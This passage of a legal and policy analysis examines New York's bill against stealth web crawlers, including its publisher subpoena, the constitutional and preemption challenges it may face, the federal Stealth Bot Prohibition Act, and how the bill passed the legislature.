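Section 1754(2) of the bill would let a publisher that has only a crawler's IP address ask a court clerk for a subpoena to find out who runs the crawler. As written, the bill wouldn't require the publisher to offer any evidence. The publisher couldn't then sue under the act, because the legislature removed that right in May but kept the subpoena.

### From a request to a name

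The text on the New York State Senate's website has five steps:

1. The publisher asks the clerk of the supreme court, which in New York is the main trial court, for a subpoena to identify "an alleged violator". A judge handles the request if there is no clerk.
2. The clerk signs the subpoena "within a reasonable period of time" and returns it to the publisher.
3. The publisher delivers it to the service provider.
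4. The service provider must "expeditiously disclose" enough information to identify the suspect, if it has that information.
5. The service provider must also preserve any relevant evidence it holds.

The bill doesn't specify what the request must contain. In practice, a publisher would have to give IP addresses and times, since a provider couldn't find the customer without them. But the publisher wouldn't have to attach its logs, estimate the harm or swear that its account was true. The clerk "shall" sign, so a clerk who thought a request was weak would have no clear basis for refusing it.

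The April version, also from the New York State Senate, required the clerk to act "expeditiously". The amendment gives a busy clerk more time but doesn't add anything to check. Delay could hurt publishers, because internet companies delete their records of who used an address after a limited time, and their duty to preserve them begins only when the subpoena arrives. That duty covers only those companies' records, and the bill doesn't stop the crawler's operator from deleting its own.

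### What a judge would normally ask

Publishers would make their request under section 3102(c) of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules. People already use that section to get information before a lawsuit, often to find out whom to sue. It allows disclosure "to aid in bringing an action" or to preserve information, "but only by court order" (New York State Senate, *Method of obtaining disclosure*, 2025).

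Judges grant these orders only if the person asking shows a good claim and explains why the information is necessary to it. In a case about Twitter accounts, the New York courts explained that nobody may use the section to find out whether they have a claim worth pursuing. Defendants' lawyers still worry about "fishing expedition" abuse, according to a practitioners' guide from the legal directory Best Lawyers.

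Requests to preserve evidence can be specific. After an elevator accident in 2025, the petitioners asked the New York courts to make the other side keep any parts it had removed and hand over maintenance records going back to a year before the accident. The crawler bill's subpoena would cover "any relevant evidence", so an internet company would have to guess what to keep and for how long.

The Appellate Division, First Department, an appeals court, added protections for anonymous speakers in *Matter of GSB Gold Std. Corp. AG v Google LLC* (2024). GSB wanted to know who ran BehindMLM, an anonymous website that had named GSB and accused various companies of fraud. The trial court ordered Google, which hosted the site, and GoDaddy, which registered its domain name, to identify the owner. Neither company opposed the request, and the owner found out only after the court had granted it.

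The appeals court cancelled the subpoenas. It held that a party seeking an anonymous speaker's identity must first make reasonable efforts to notify the speaker. If the speaker then asserts a right to anonymity, the court should weigh that right against the strength of the claim. A crawler's operator may not count as a speaker, and a newspaper with only an IP address would struggle to notify anyone. But Google and GoDaddy's silence suggests a practical problem with the crawler bill, which relies on service providers to defend their customers and doesn't require anyone to tell those customers about the subpoena.

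The bill leaves unclear how many of these safeguards would apply to its subpoenas. An internet company could argue that "pursuant to" keeps all of section 3102(c) in force, including the court order and the need for a good claim. Publishers could reply that the bill has a clerk issue the subpoenas, with a judge only as a substitute, and clerks don't normally weigh evidence. Courts tend to apply a specific new procedure over an older general one, so the publishers would probably win. Martinez and colleagues see "some inherent judicial oversight" in the process, but there wouldn't be much if a clerk simply signed the subpoena.

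### What the name would be for

In the April version, the subpoena was obviously meant to let the publisher find out whom to sue under the act. Now the publisher could pass the name to the attorney general. The bill refers to "an action" without specifying whose, so it probably allows this. The name could also help the attorney general, since the bill doesn't expressly give that office a subpoena power. But if the attorney general declined the case, the publisher would still have the name.

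The publisher could also sue under other laws, such as contract law. Many news sites' terms of use forbid scraping, but a contract claim requires evidence that the operator accepted those terms, and a hidden crawler typically hasn't clicked to accept them. Register.com's contract claim against Verio was stronger because Verio had seen the terms many times and admitted knowing them. An operator whose crawler logs in with a paid subscription has probably accepted the terms, but then the publisher already has an account name and payment details to investigate.

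A trespass claim would again depend on how much load the crawler put on the newspaper's servers. Copyright is the most natural claim against someone who copies whole stories. It protects a story's wording but not the facts in it, so it would be less useful against a company that collected only school budget figures.

A publisher with a good contract or trespass claim can already ask a New York judge to order disclosure of the operator's name, and one with a copyright claim can ask a federal judge. The new subpoena would save these publishers time and legal fees, which matters to a small newspaper. It would make the biggest difference to publishers whose claims are too weak to persuade a judge, and the risk of abuse is also greatest in those cases.

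Martinez and colleagues point out that the bill doesn't appear to restrict what a publisher does with the information. A publisher could send the operator a letter demanding that the crawling stop, or bring an unrelated claim. It could presumably also offer a licence, share the operator's name with other publishers or print it.

### The federal copyright subpoena

Much of the subpoena's wording comes from section 512(h) of the federal copyright statute, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. That section lets a copyright owner ask the clerk of a federal district court for a subpoena to identify an alleged infringer. According to Boston University's *Subpoenas to Identify Infringers*, the clerk checks for a notice of the infringement, the proposed subpoena and a sworn declaration in which the owner promises to use the name only to protect its copyright.

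New York's bill copies the order to disclose "information sufficient to identify" the suspect almost word for word, but leaves out the notice and the declaration. It also keeps a reference to "the proposed subpoena", although it never requires the publisher to submit one.

*Court Orders Unmasking Subpoena of Alleged Infringers* (2021), on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the federal subpoena procedure a "historical anachronism" that does little to weigh the alleged infringer's privacy. The clerk has no discretion, and no judge reviews the request. The New York bill would keep this quick process but require less of the person requesting the subpoena.

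The best-known limit on the federal subpoena comes from RIAA v. Verizon (2003). The RIAA, the American record companies' trade association, had the IP addresses of people sharing music from their own computers, but only their internet providers could match the addresses to names. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that section 512(h) doesn't authorize subpoenas to a company that merely carries traffic. The required notice must identify material the company can remove or block, and Verizon wasn't storing the songs.

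Two other appeals courts have since agreed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Court Limits Use of DMCA Subpoenas to Unmask Internet Subscribers*. In the newer ruling, *In re Subpoena Internet Subscribers* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order cancelling the film company Capstone Studios' subpoena for the names of 29 Cox customers. The court reasoned, in a passage quoted by EFF, that a carrier "cannot remove or disable access to infringing content", so it can't receive a valid notice.

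This reasoning wouldn't help an internet company in New York, because the crawler bill doesn't require a notice. The bill's definition of a service provider also closely follows the federal statute's definition of a company that only carries traffic. The federal statute has a broader definition that includes companies that store customers' material, but the bill doesn't use it. A publisher could therefore use the New York subpoena to get a name from Verizon that it couldn't get with the federal subpoena.

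| | Ordinary New York request | Federal copyright subpoena | Crawler bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | Judge | Clerk | Clerk |
| What the requester must provide | Facts that support a good claim | Notice of infringement and sworn declaration | Not specified |
| Companies that can receive it | Any with the necessary information | Hosts, but not companies that only carry traffic | Companies that carry traffic |
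| Limit on using the name | Up to the judge | Only to protect copyright | None stated |

### Cloud hosts, VPNs and proxy sellers

The bill defines a service provider as an entity offering "the transmission, routing or providing of connections" for broadcast or online communications. The customer must choose the material and the points it travels between, and the provider must pass it on "without modification". The April version covered only digital communications. The May amendment added broadcast communications, which makes little practical difference because crawlers fetch web pages over the internet.

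Home internet companies plainly qualify. VPNs probably do too, because they deliver the page unaltered. Martinez and colleagues list both VPNs and proxy providers among the businesses the bill may affect. But some VPNs keep no record of which customer used which address. The bill requires a provider to disclose only information it has, so a subpoena to one of these VPNs might produce nothing.

A cloud host is a harder case because it connects a crawler's computer to the internet but also rents out that computer, which goes well beyond carrying traffic. The definition covers any "entity offering" connections, so a publisher could argue that it includes a company like Amazon even if most of Amazon's cloud business is something else. A host could reply that its role in the particular visit should decide the matter, as Cox's did under federal law. The publisher's reading seems slightly better,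 but the uncertainty is a serious flaw in the drafting because many crawlers run in data centres and a cloud host is likely to know who is paying for the machine.

Proxy sellers fit the definition of a service provider if they only relay a customer's requests. A scraping vendor that fetches a story, removes the advertisements and returns clean text modifies the content, so it probably wouldn't fit. A publisher could try to identify the vendor itself as an alleged violator, but couldn't use this subpoena to make the vendor name its customers.

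If an AI agent runs on an AI company's servers, the IP address leads to that company, which isn't acting as a carrier when it runs the agent. The publisher would therefore have trouble using the subpoena to learn which reader sent the agent. If the reader runs the agent at home, the address leads to the reader's internet company, which has to answer the subpoena.

### Two thousand homes

Suppose a regional newspaper finds 40,000 requests in one day from 2,000 home connections. Each home averages 20 pages, about what a keen reader might open, but together the requests cover the paper's 2019 archive in order, and they all carry the same outdated Chrome user-agent string. The newspaper suspects one operator is using residential proxies.

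The addresses belong to four internet companies, so the newspaper gets four subpoenas. It has to treat the 2,000 customers as alleged violators, although it believes a single unknown operator is responsible. A careful internet company could reply that it has nothing "sufficient to identify" the violator, because it knows who pays for each connection but not who deployed the crawler. A less careful company would send the newspaper its customers' names.

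If the newspaper is right about 95% of the addresses, 100 of the 2,000 homes belong to ordinary readers. The newspaper's log already shows which stories each address requested, so adding names would show what identifiable households read, perhaps including stories about illness or bankruptcy. The other 1,900 homes could lose privacy in the same way, because the log would include their own reading as well as the crawler's requests.

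Many of those 1,900 households may not know that anyone used their connection. A free app can let a proxy seller route traffic through a phone or television, and few people read the terms. In the Cox case, one customer objected that he hadn't downloaded the film and that his Wi-Fi had been unsecured, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *In re Subpoena Internet Subscribers of Cox Communications, LLC*. A New York household that received a threatening letter might have to pay a lawyer to explain that it hadn't deployed the crawler.

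To find the operator, the newspaper would have to persuade some of the households to check their devices, identify the app and work out which proxy seller was behind it. It could then subpoena the seller for the identity of the customer who sent the requests. The bill gives publishers no power to question the households, and a seller abroad might ignore a New York subpoena. The subpoena works better against operators who are easier to trace. If this one had sent all 40,000 requests from one rented server, a single subpoena to the host might have been enough, provided the host counted as a service provider.

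### Anonymity and accountability

EFF and its co-signers object that publishers could unmask people "without any showing of misconduct or actual injury". Their letter to Hochul calls this "unchecked authority to obtain judicial subpoenas". NetChoice makes a similar complaint and says the procedure invites abusive litigation. The Internet Archive also argues that publishers could force disclosure without first showing evidence of wrongdoing.

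The letter is right that the bill doesn't list anything a publisher must prove. "Unchecked" slightly overstates the problem, because someone who learned about a subpoena in time could ask a judge to cancel it, as the owner of BehindMLM did. But that is little help to someone who finds out after the internet company has disclosed their name. The letter is wrong to describe the bill as "criminalizing" automated access, since it provides only for civil penalties.

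The danger is clearest when the publisher is under investigation. A reporter who ran a small disguised script from home to check a newspaper's subscription prices would probably not violate the act. But the newspaper could allege a violation, get the reporter's name before the story is published, and start calling the reporter's employer. A judge who asked for evidence of harm might have refused the request.

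Publishers answer that crawler operators have made themselves impossible to hold responsible. Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance, quoted in TV Technology's *New York Cracks Down on AI Bots*, says the bill brings "transparency and accountability for bad actors" and gives publishers the tools to defend themselves. The subpoena would be useless if a newspaper had to prove who ran a crawler before it could ask for the name.

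But a publisher can show that it was harmed without knowing who did it. The newspaper in the example could give a judge its logs, an engineer's estimate of the load and an explanation of why the addresses seem to belong to one crawler. Even that might be expensive for a small paper. A sworn statement to the clerk, with the relevant part of the log attached, would cost much less and discourage requests based on a guess.

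The legislature could also adopt the federal requirement that requesters promise how they will use a customer's name, and give customers time to object before their internet company discloses it. The man with the unsecured Wi-Fi was able to object because Cox's customers received a notice. These changes would slow publishers down, but the internet company could preserve its records while it waited.

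## Challenges in court, and the federal bill

If Hochul signs the bill, opponents will have about 90 days to ask a federal judge to block it before it takes effect. They could argue that it forces companies to speak, restricts the gathering of public information, is too vague, conflicts with copyright law or regulates business outside New York. The first argument has the best chance, mostly against the requirement to list every possible use. Congress could also override the law, although one federal bill that also targets hidden crawlers would leave it in place.

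### Making a company speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel statements, including the disclosures that New York would require from crawlers. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts use for laws requiring disclosures. Strict scrutiny usually applies when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. For commercial speech, the *Central Hudson* test requires that the state have a substantial interest and that the law directly advance it without regulating more than necessary.

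The easiest standard for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

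In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this standard to notices about state services, including abortion, that California required of licensed anti-abortion pregnancy centres, noting that abortion was a controversial topic. The Court also rejected a separate notice for unlicensed centres as unduly burdensome, because an advertisement might have had to carry the 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. Since then, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, businesses have had more success arguing that even factual disclosures are controversial. Courts have struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

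A crawler's name, version and company are facts and seem uncontroversial. The list of uses is more open to challenge. Harbor Search, the invented company behind HarborBot, can state as a fact that it is building a search index. But listing everything anyone could ever do with a news story requires prediction, and Harbor might have to reveal a product it hasn't announced. A court could find that duty unduly burdensome under *Zauderer*, or broader than necessary under *Central Hudson* because a list of planned uses would give publishers most of what they need.

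A court would first have to decide whether these disclosures are commercial speech, because a user-agent string doesn't advertise anything. The closest precedent is xAI's challenge to a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal thought the summaries probably were commercial speech, because they help people compare products in an "actual or potential" transaction. New York has a decent argument that its disclosures are similar, since a publisher can use a crawler's declaration to decide whether to offer its owner a licence. That argument fails for a historian or an archive with nothing to buy or sell, so a court might apply strict scrutiny to the disclosure requirement in their case.

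On 4 March 2026, Bernal refused to suspend California's AI transparency law while xAI's case against it continued, but applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer* and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* therefore overstates California's success when it calls the decision the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July 2026, CAIDP, a policy group that tracks the case, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected an opinion later in the year.

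The Ninth Circuit's opinion wouldn't bind courts in New York, which follow the Second Circuit. That court has been more receptive to disclosure laws. It applied *Zauderer* to Vermont's labels for light bulbs containing mercury in 2001 and to New York City's calorie counts in 2009, though neither rule was meant to correct misleading advertising.

Recent decisions by trial judges in New York also favour the state. The law firm Benesch (2025) reported that a law requiring businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has set a price survived a First Amendment challenge from retailers. The retailers appealed to the Second Circuit, where the privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief supporting the law in February. On 26 August 2026, a judge dismissed X's challenge to a law that makes social media companies disclose how they monitor hate speech and disinformation, Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters.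 The Ninth Circuit had blocked a similar California law in 2024. If New York can require disclosures on such a contentious subject, it can probably require a crawler to name its company.

Hochul may be more cautious than the judges. On 20 November she vetoed a bill requiring generative AI systems to warn users about inaccurate answers, saying it might raise "constitutional and pragmatic challenges" (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Her main objection was that the warning would apply even to artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. That objection doesn't apply to the crawler bill, which places no requirements on what an AI system writes.

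If a court rejected the list of uses, the rest of the act could survive. Section 1755 of the New York State Senate text requires courts to limit a ruling to the part they find invalid. A stealth crawler would then be one that failed to identify its software, version and company, and the ban on using it harmfully would still make sense. Publishers would keep the identification requirement, which is the easiest part of the law to check.

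### Gathering public information

*EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul to Reject* (Alajaji and Noble, 2026) quotes the groups' view that the bill "harms free expression". One version of that argument is that the First Amendment protects collecting public information as well as publishing it. The leading case on scraping is *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), in which researchers wanted to use automated tools and fake profiles to find out whether housing and job websites discriminated by race. The sites' terms of service prohibited both methods, and the researchers feared prosecution under the federal computer crime law.

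Judge John Bates, in Washington, let part of the researchers' First Amendment claim go ahead. He compared scraping a public page to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. But the case never produced a final constitutional ruling. Two years later, Bates decided that merely breaking a website's terms wasn't a crime under that law, so the researchers weren't at risk of prosecution under it.

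*Sandvig* helps a reporter investigating whether a newspaper charges loyal readers more, because a disclosure requirement can defeat this kind of research almost as surely as a ban.

New York could reply that journalists have to obey general laws. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a source sue two newspapers that had broken a promise to keep his name secret, because the law on promises applies to everyone. Iowa's law against lying to get into a farm may be a closer comparison. Animal welfare groups challenged it because it would stop undercover investigations. In 2021, a federal appeals court upheld the ban on entering by deception, reasoning that such lies cause a legal harm, trespass. The crawler bill likewise punishes concealment only when it comes with a burden or economic harm.

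Because of that harm requirement, a court is unlikely to strike down the whole act on this ground. A reporter or academic whom the attorney general pursued would have a much better case, and a judge could rule for that person while leaving the law in force against AI companies. But the ruling would come late for someone whose name a publisher had already obtained by subpoena.

### Vagueness

A law violates the constitutional guarantee of due process if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it as they please. The Supreme Court said in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that it allows more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal laws, partly because businesses can be expected to look up the rules that affect them. It allows less when a law threatens free speech. A law is also more likely to survive if it covers only people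 who act knowingly, since nobody can then break it by accident.

The crawler bill imposes civil penalties on businesses, which helps the state defend it in court, but it also affects speech and has no knowledge requirement. NetChoice urges lawmakers to vote against the bill, arguing that liability would be unpredictable. It doesn't cite the Constitution, but the same complaint would be the core of a lawsuit.

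The open-ended list of uses and the undefined word "burden" are easier to challenge than the uncertainty about which outlets count. A company can avoid that uncertainty by identifying its crawler on every site, and judges regularly interpret words like "substantial."

The state could ask the courts to read the Act narrowly. A recent case about New York's law on hateful conduct on social media shows how that might work. The Second Circuit thought that law would be constitutional on one interpretation but not on another, and it sent three questions about the law's meaning to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court and the final authority on what New York statutes mean. Mann and Polster (2026), in *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York's Hateful Conduct Law*, report that a divided Court of Appeals chose an interpretation likely to save the statute.

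The Court of Appeals could do the same here by limiting the list to the operator's own current and planned uses, which would also weaken the compelled-speech argument. That reading is a stretch, though, because "could be used for" is broader than "will use for", and judges can narrow a statute only as far as its wording allows.

### Does disclosure conflict with copyright?

Congress has reserved copyright largely to federal law. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces a state-law claim if it concerns the kind of work that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one that copyright grants, such as the right to control copying. A state claim can survive if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, but courts disagree about which elements are enough.

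*ML Genius v. Google* (2022) shows how strict the test can be. Genius, a website of song lyrics, suspected that Google was showing its transcriptions in search results. To prove it, Genius hid the words "red handed" in some lyrics, using straight and curly apostrophes as Morse code. It didn't own the copyright in the songs, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The Second Circuit rejected the claim as an attempt to control copying through contract law, but its order doesn't bind later courts.

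*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) went further. X sued Bright Data, which collected public posts and sold the data. Users owned most of the copyright in those posts. Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, ruled that X's state-law claims over copying and selling the posts conflicted with the purpose of federal copyright law. Those claims would have let X forbid uses that copyright law permits and charge for material it didn't own. Alsup also dismissed X's trespass claim because X hadn't plausibly shown that the scraping impaired its servers.

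New York's bill differs from both claims because it doesn't forbid a crawler from copying if the crawler makes the disclosures. A crawler could also violate the bill without copying anything, by hiding its identity and overloading a site. The attorney general brings the case on behalf of the public, and publishers gain no right to refuse a use or collect a fee.

The preemption argument becomes much stronger if the attorney general claims economic harm from how a company used the text it collected, rather than from the crawling itself. If the claim is that readers cancelled subscriptions because a chatbot summarised a newspaper's stories, a court might well decide that copyright should settle whether that use was lawful. Copyright law has nothing to do with overloaded servers or the cost of detecting disguised crawlers, so the attorney general would do better to sue over those.

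To qualify for protection under the bill, an outlet must make a "substantial expenditure of labor, skill, and money". The Supreme Court used nearly the same words in *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), when it stopped a news agency from selling a rival's fresh reports as its own. Federal copyright law has since displaced most claims of that kind, and a company's lawyers would probably mention this history in a challenge. The similar wording suggests that the drafters wanted to protect publishers' investment in news, but the phrase only helps to define which outlets count, so a court is unlikely to strike down the bill because of it.

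### A New York rule for crawlers everywhere

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states, and courts have long inferred that states may not burden that trade too heavily. NetChoice warns that a "bespoke New York requirement" could undermine the national standard for identifying crawlers. In court, a challenger would argue that a Texas company sending a crawler from Virginia to an Ohio newspaper shouldn't have to follow New York's rules.

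That argument was stronger before *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were confined in small pens, wherever the farm was. The state produces very little pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost, but the Supreme Court ruled against them. It rejected the idea that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states, and stressed that the main concern is discrimination against out-of-state businesses. Most of the justices kept an older balancing test, under which a law that doesn't discriminate fails only if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

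The crawler bill doesn't favour New Yorkers. A Manhattan start-up has the same duties as one in Texas, and an Ohio paper with enough New York readers gets the same protection as The Post-Standard. Adding a company's name to every request is a small burden. Providing the full list of uses is a heavier one, but the companies would have to show that this burden clearly outweighed the benefit to New York's publishers and readers. Courts rarely find that it does.

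Opponents can cite one older case, *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), in which a federal judge in Manhattan blocked a New York law against sending children sexual material online, partly because website owners anywhere in the country might have had to obey it. *Ross* weakens much of that reasoning, but it doesn't let a state directly regulate dealings between outsiders who have no connection to that state. The crawler's visit from Texas to the Ohio newspaper comes close to such a dealing. The newspaper has a thousand readers in New York, but the crawler's operator may have nothing there. A court could refuse to apply the act to such visits and still uphold it for companies that do business in the state.

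### Washington's efforts to override state AI laws

Congress can override state laws on subjects within its power, and some members have been trying to do this with state AI laws since 2025. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including laws that unconstitutionally compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information.

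An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. The task force would have to persuade a judge, presumably with the same arguments about speech and interstate trade that a company would make. The crawler bill would be a plausible target because it requires disclosures and names AI agents. But it is only partly an AI law, since it also covers ordinary search engines and a hedge fund's scraper.

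Two newer proposals in Congress would override state laws directly. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft as barring states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

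The crawler bill probably falls outside that phrase, because its duties don't depend on whether anyone is developing a model. It applies to GPTBot, which gathers training data, but also to programs that fetch a page to answer a question or build a search index. An AI company could reply that gathering text is an essential step in developing a model, and that the bill's supporters have talked mostly about AI. But supporters' speeches may not count for much. In the xAI case, Sokhansanj and Arnold note, Bernal gave little weight to a supporter's testimony that California's law was about bias, because the statute didn't mention bias.

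The Senate proposal is harder to assess because nobody had published a text by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides and others close to the talks. The majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would make developers of the most advanced models guard against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe releases. It would also override state AI laws. If it overrode only state laws on the same subject, it would not affect the crawler bill, which deals with overloaded news servers rather than catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. If it overrode every state law that affects an AI company, it could override the crawler bill too.

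### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

While some members of Congress want fewer state rules for AI, others want a national version of New York's bill. Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, H.R. 9915, on 23 July 2026 with Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Gus Bilirakis, another Florida Republican. The text on Lee's website, U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), would protect every website, digital platform and online service, whether or not it publishes journalism and regardless of the size of its audience. Martinez and colleagues describe the federal bill as broader than New York's in scope and prohibitions.

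The federal bill's definition of a bot copies New York's definition of a crawler almost word for word, including "client" and "user agent", so it too could cover ordinary browsers. The bill defines a stealth bot as one that doesn't disclose its identity and purpose beforehand.

The first prohibited act is deploying a stealth bot in a way "reasonably likely to damage, impair, or burden" a site's technical or commercial operation. This ban doesn't require intent or any connection with AI. It also applies to anyone who directs a stealth bot or causes someone else to deploy it. An AI company that sends a list of addresses to a scraping vendor would therefore have difficulty claiming to be only a customer, a claim it might make under New York's bill.

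H.R. 9915's second ban applies to intentionally hiding a bot's nature so that it appears human, "for use in connection with a generative AI model or service". The government must prove intent but not harm. In DataDome's test of Grok, for example, some requests appeared to come from a person's browser, but 16 requests were too few to burden the site. A case under New York's bill would probably fail for lack of harm, and the test site also wasn't a news outlet. Under H.R. 9915, the case would depend on whether xAI meant its software to pass for a person.

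An AI agent that opens pages in an ordinary copy of Chrome is a harder case. Its maker may have chosen Chrome to make the agent look human, or only because websites work properly in it. The bill doesn't specify whether leaving the browser's default user-agent string in place counts as intentional concealment.

H.R. 9915 handles the list of uses better. It requires a bot to disclose "any proposed use and purpose" of a page's content, and gives examples such as search indexing, training and fine-tuning. Common Crawl could comply. The disclosure would also be closer to a plain fact, so the requirement should be easier to defend under the First Amendment. The bill also doesn't specify what a valid user-agent string must contain, so leaving out a version number probably wouldn't make a crawler a stealth bot.

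The wider protection also means that the federal bill covers more crawlers that are useful. A tool that compares television prices has no duties under New York's bill, but it would under the federal one. The federal bill would also cover the disguised crawler that The Markup used on Amazon. That crawler would be legal only if it was unlikely to burden Amazon, a condition that a small investigation would probably meet. The ban on appearing human would apply only if the reporters used generative AI, as many now would.

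### Enforcement and New York's place beside it

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, could sue for an injunction and a penalty of up to $53,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation. State attorneys general could also sue in federal court, after notifying the FTC where feasible, and could seek compensation for their residents. They couldn't bring a new case against a company that the federal government was already suing over the same violation. The bill wouldn't give website owners a right to sue or to obtain a subpoena.

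The two bills compare like this:

| | New York's bill | H.R. 9915 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites protected | News outlets that meet four tests | Any website, platform or online service |
| Uses to disclose | Everything the content "could be used for" | Any proposed use |
| Conduct forbidden | Deploying a stealth crawler in a way that would burden an outlet or cause economic harm | Deploying a stealth bot in a way likely to burden a site; intentionally making a bot appear human in connection with generative AI |
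| Intent required | Not stated | Only for appearing human |
| Who can sue | New York attorney general | FTC and state attorneys general |
| Maximum penalty | $15,000 per day for each violation | $53,000 for each violation |
| Subpoena for publishers | Yes | No |
| Takes effect | 90th day after becoming law | 180 days after becoming law |

The federal bill doesn't define what counts as a single violation either. If HarborBot burdened three newspapers every day for 30 days and a court counted one violation per site, the federal maximum would be $159,000, compared with $1.35 million in New York. If the court counted each site on each day, the federal maximum would be $4.77 million. New York's total would stay the same because its penalty is already daily.

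The federal bill's drafting needs work. It doesn't authorise the FTC to issue regulations, yet it lets states sue over violations of "a regulation promulgated" under it. One heading refers to a severability clause, but the text beneath it doesn't contain one. The sponsors also describe the bill loosely. *Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act to Increase Transparency* (Office of Rep. Laurel Lee, 2026) describes a general requirement for crawlers to identify themselves, but the bill punishes a failure to do so only when the bot is likely to burden a site. In the same announcement, Bilirakis objects to bots that profit from news without permission or compensation, but the bill requires neither.

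The federal bill's backers include the News/Media Alliance, The New York Times, News Corp and Reddit, which isn't a news outlet and would gain nothing from New York's bill. The AI developer Bria also supports it. In *Reps. Foushee, Lee, Bilirakis Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2026), Bria's Vered Horesh says of the disclosure rule, "we are asking for that rule to apply to us". Bria's support weakens the claim that no AI developer could accept such a rule, though one company's support isn't evidence that the industry agrees.

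H.R. 9915 would not displace New York's law. It preserves "any right, limitation, or remedy" under other federal or state laws, so a crawler's operator might have to comply with both. New York's attorney general could bring a case under either law or both. Unlike the state bill, the federal law would allow the attorney general to seek compensation on behalf of New York residents, perhaps including a local newspaper. But if Congress also passed a broad override of state AI laws, a court would have to decide whether the override or H.R. 9915's clause preserving state laws prevailed.

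That question may never arise. The U.S. House of Representatives sent the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day Lee introduced it, and no later action is known. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if the bill hasn't passed both chambers and reached the president by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

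## How the bill passed, who fought over it, and the governor's decision

New York's bill moved much faster than the federal one until it needed the governor's approval. The legislature passed it 50 days after Senator Michael Gianaris introduced it, and only one senator voted against it. As of 5 December 2026, six months after it passed, Governor Kathy Hochul is not known to have signed or vetoed it. The legislature is also not known to have formally delivered it to her, which is when her deadline to decide starts to run.

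### Fifty days in Albany

Gianaris, the Senate's deputy majority leader, introduced the bill on 16 April. Assembly member Steven Otis sponsored a companion bill, with Alex Bores as co-sponsor. The table combines the steps listed by FastDemocracy, including in its *A 11292* (2026), with the votes reported in PPC Land's *New York passes bill forcing AI crawlers to identify themselves* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Senate | Assembly |
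|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Gianaris introduces S.9934 | |
| 8 May | | A.11292 introduced at Otis's request |
| 12 May | Bill amended, becoming S.9934-A | |
| 13 May | | Science and Technology Committee approves |
| 20 May | | Codes Committee approves |
| 21 May | Internet and Technology Committee approves, 6–1 | |
| 2 June | Full Senate passes, 60–1 | |
| 5 June | | Full Assembly passes the Senate's bill |

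The Assembly's first committee took five days to approve the bill. According to the News/Media Alliance, Otis chairs that committee, which probably helped. The two houses seem to have agreed on the new wording early. The state's drafting office numbers successive drafts, and in the copies published by the New York State Senate, the Senate's amended text has a lower number than the Assembly's bill. Lawmakers therefore probably wrote the amendment before Otis's bill appeared on 8 May, although the Senate didn't adopt it until four days later.

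Senator Walczyk cast the only vote against the bill on the Senate floor, and Senator Parker was absent. PPC Land gives no reason for Walczyk's vote.

On 5 June the Assembly substituted the Senate's bill for its own and passed it. Substitution is routine in Albany because both houses must pass the same bill before it can go to the governor. According to Bloomberg Government, the bill was the last one the Assembly passed that day before the session ended. The size of the majority is unclear. PPC Land describes the margins in both houses as near-unanimous but gives a count only for the Senate, while Government Technology reports that the bill "sailed through" the Assembly.

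In a memo explaining the bill's purpose, quoted by Bloomberg Government, Gianaris wrote that stealth crawlers let technology companies "free ride off of the hard work of dedicated journalists" and divert readers from publishers' own sites. The bill's sponsors also complained that bots overload news organisations with traffic.

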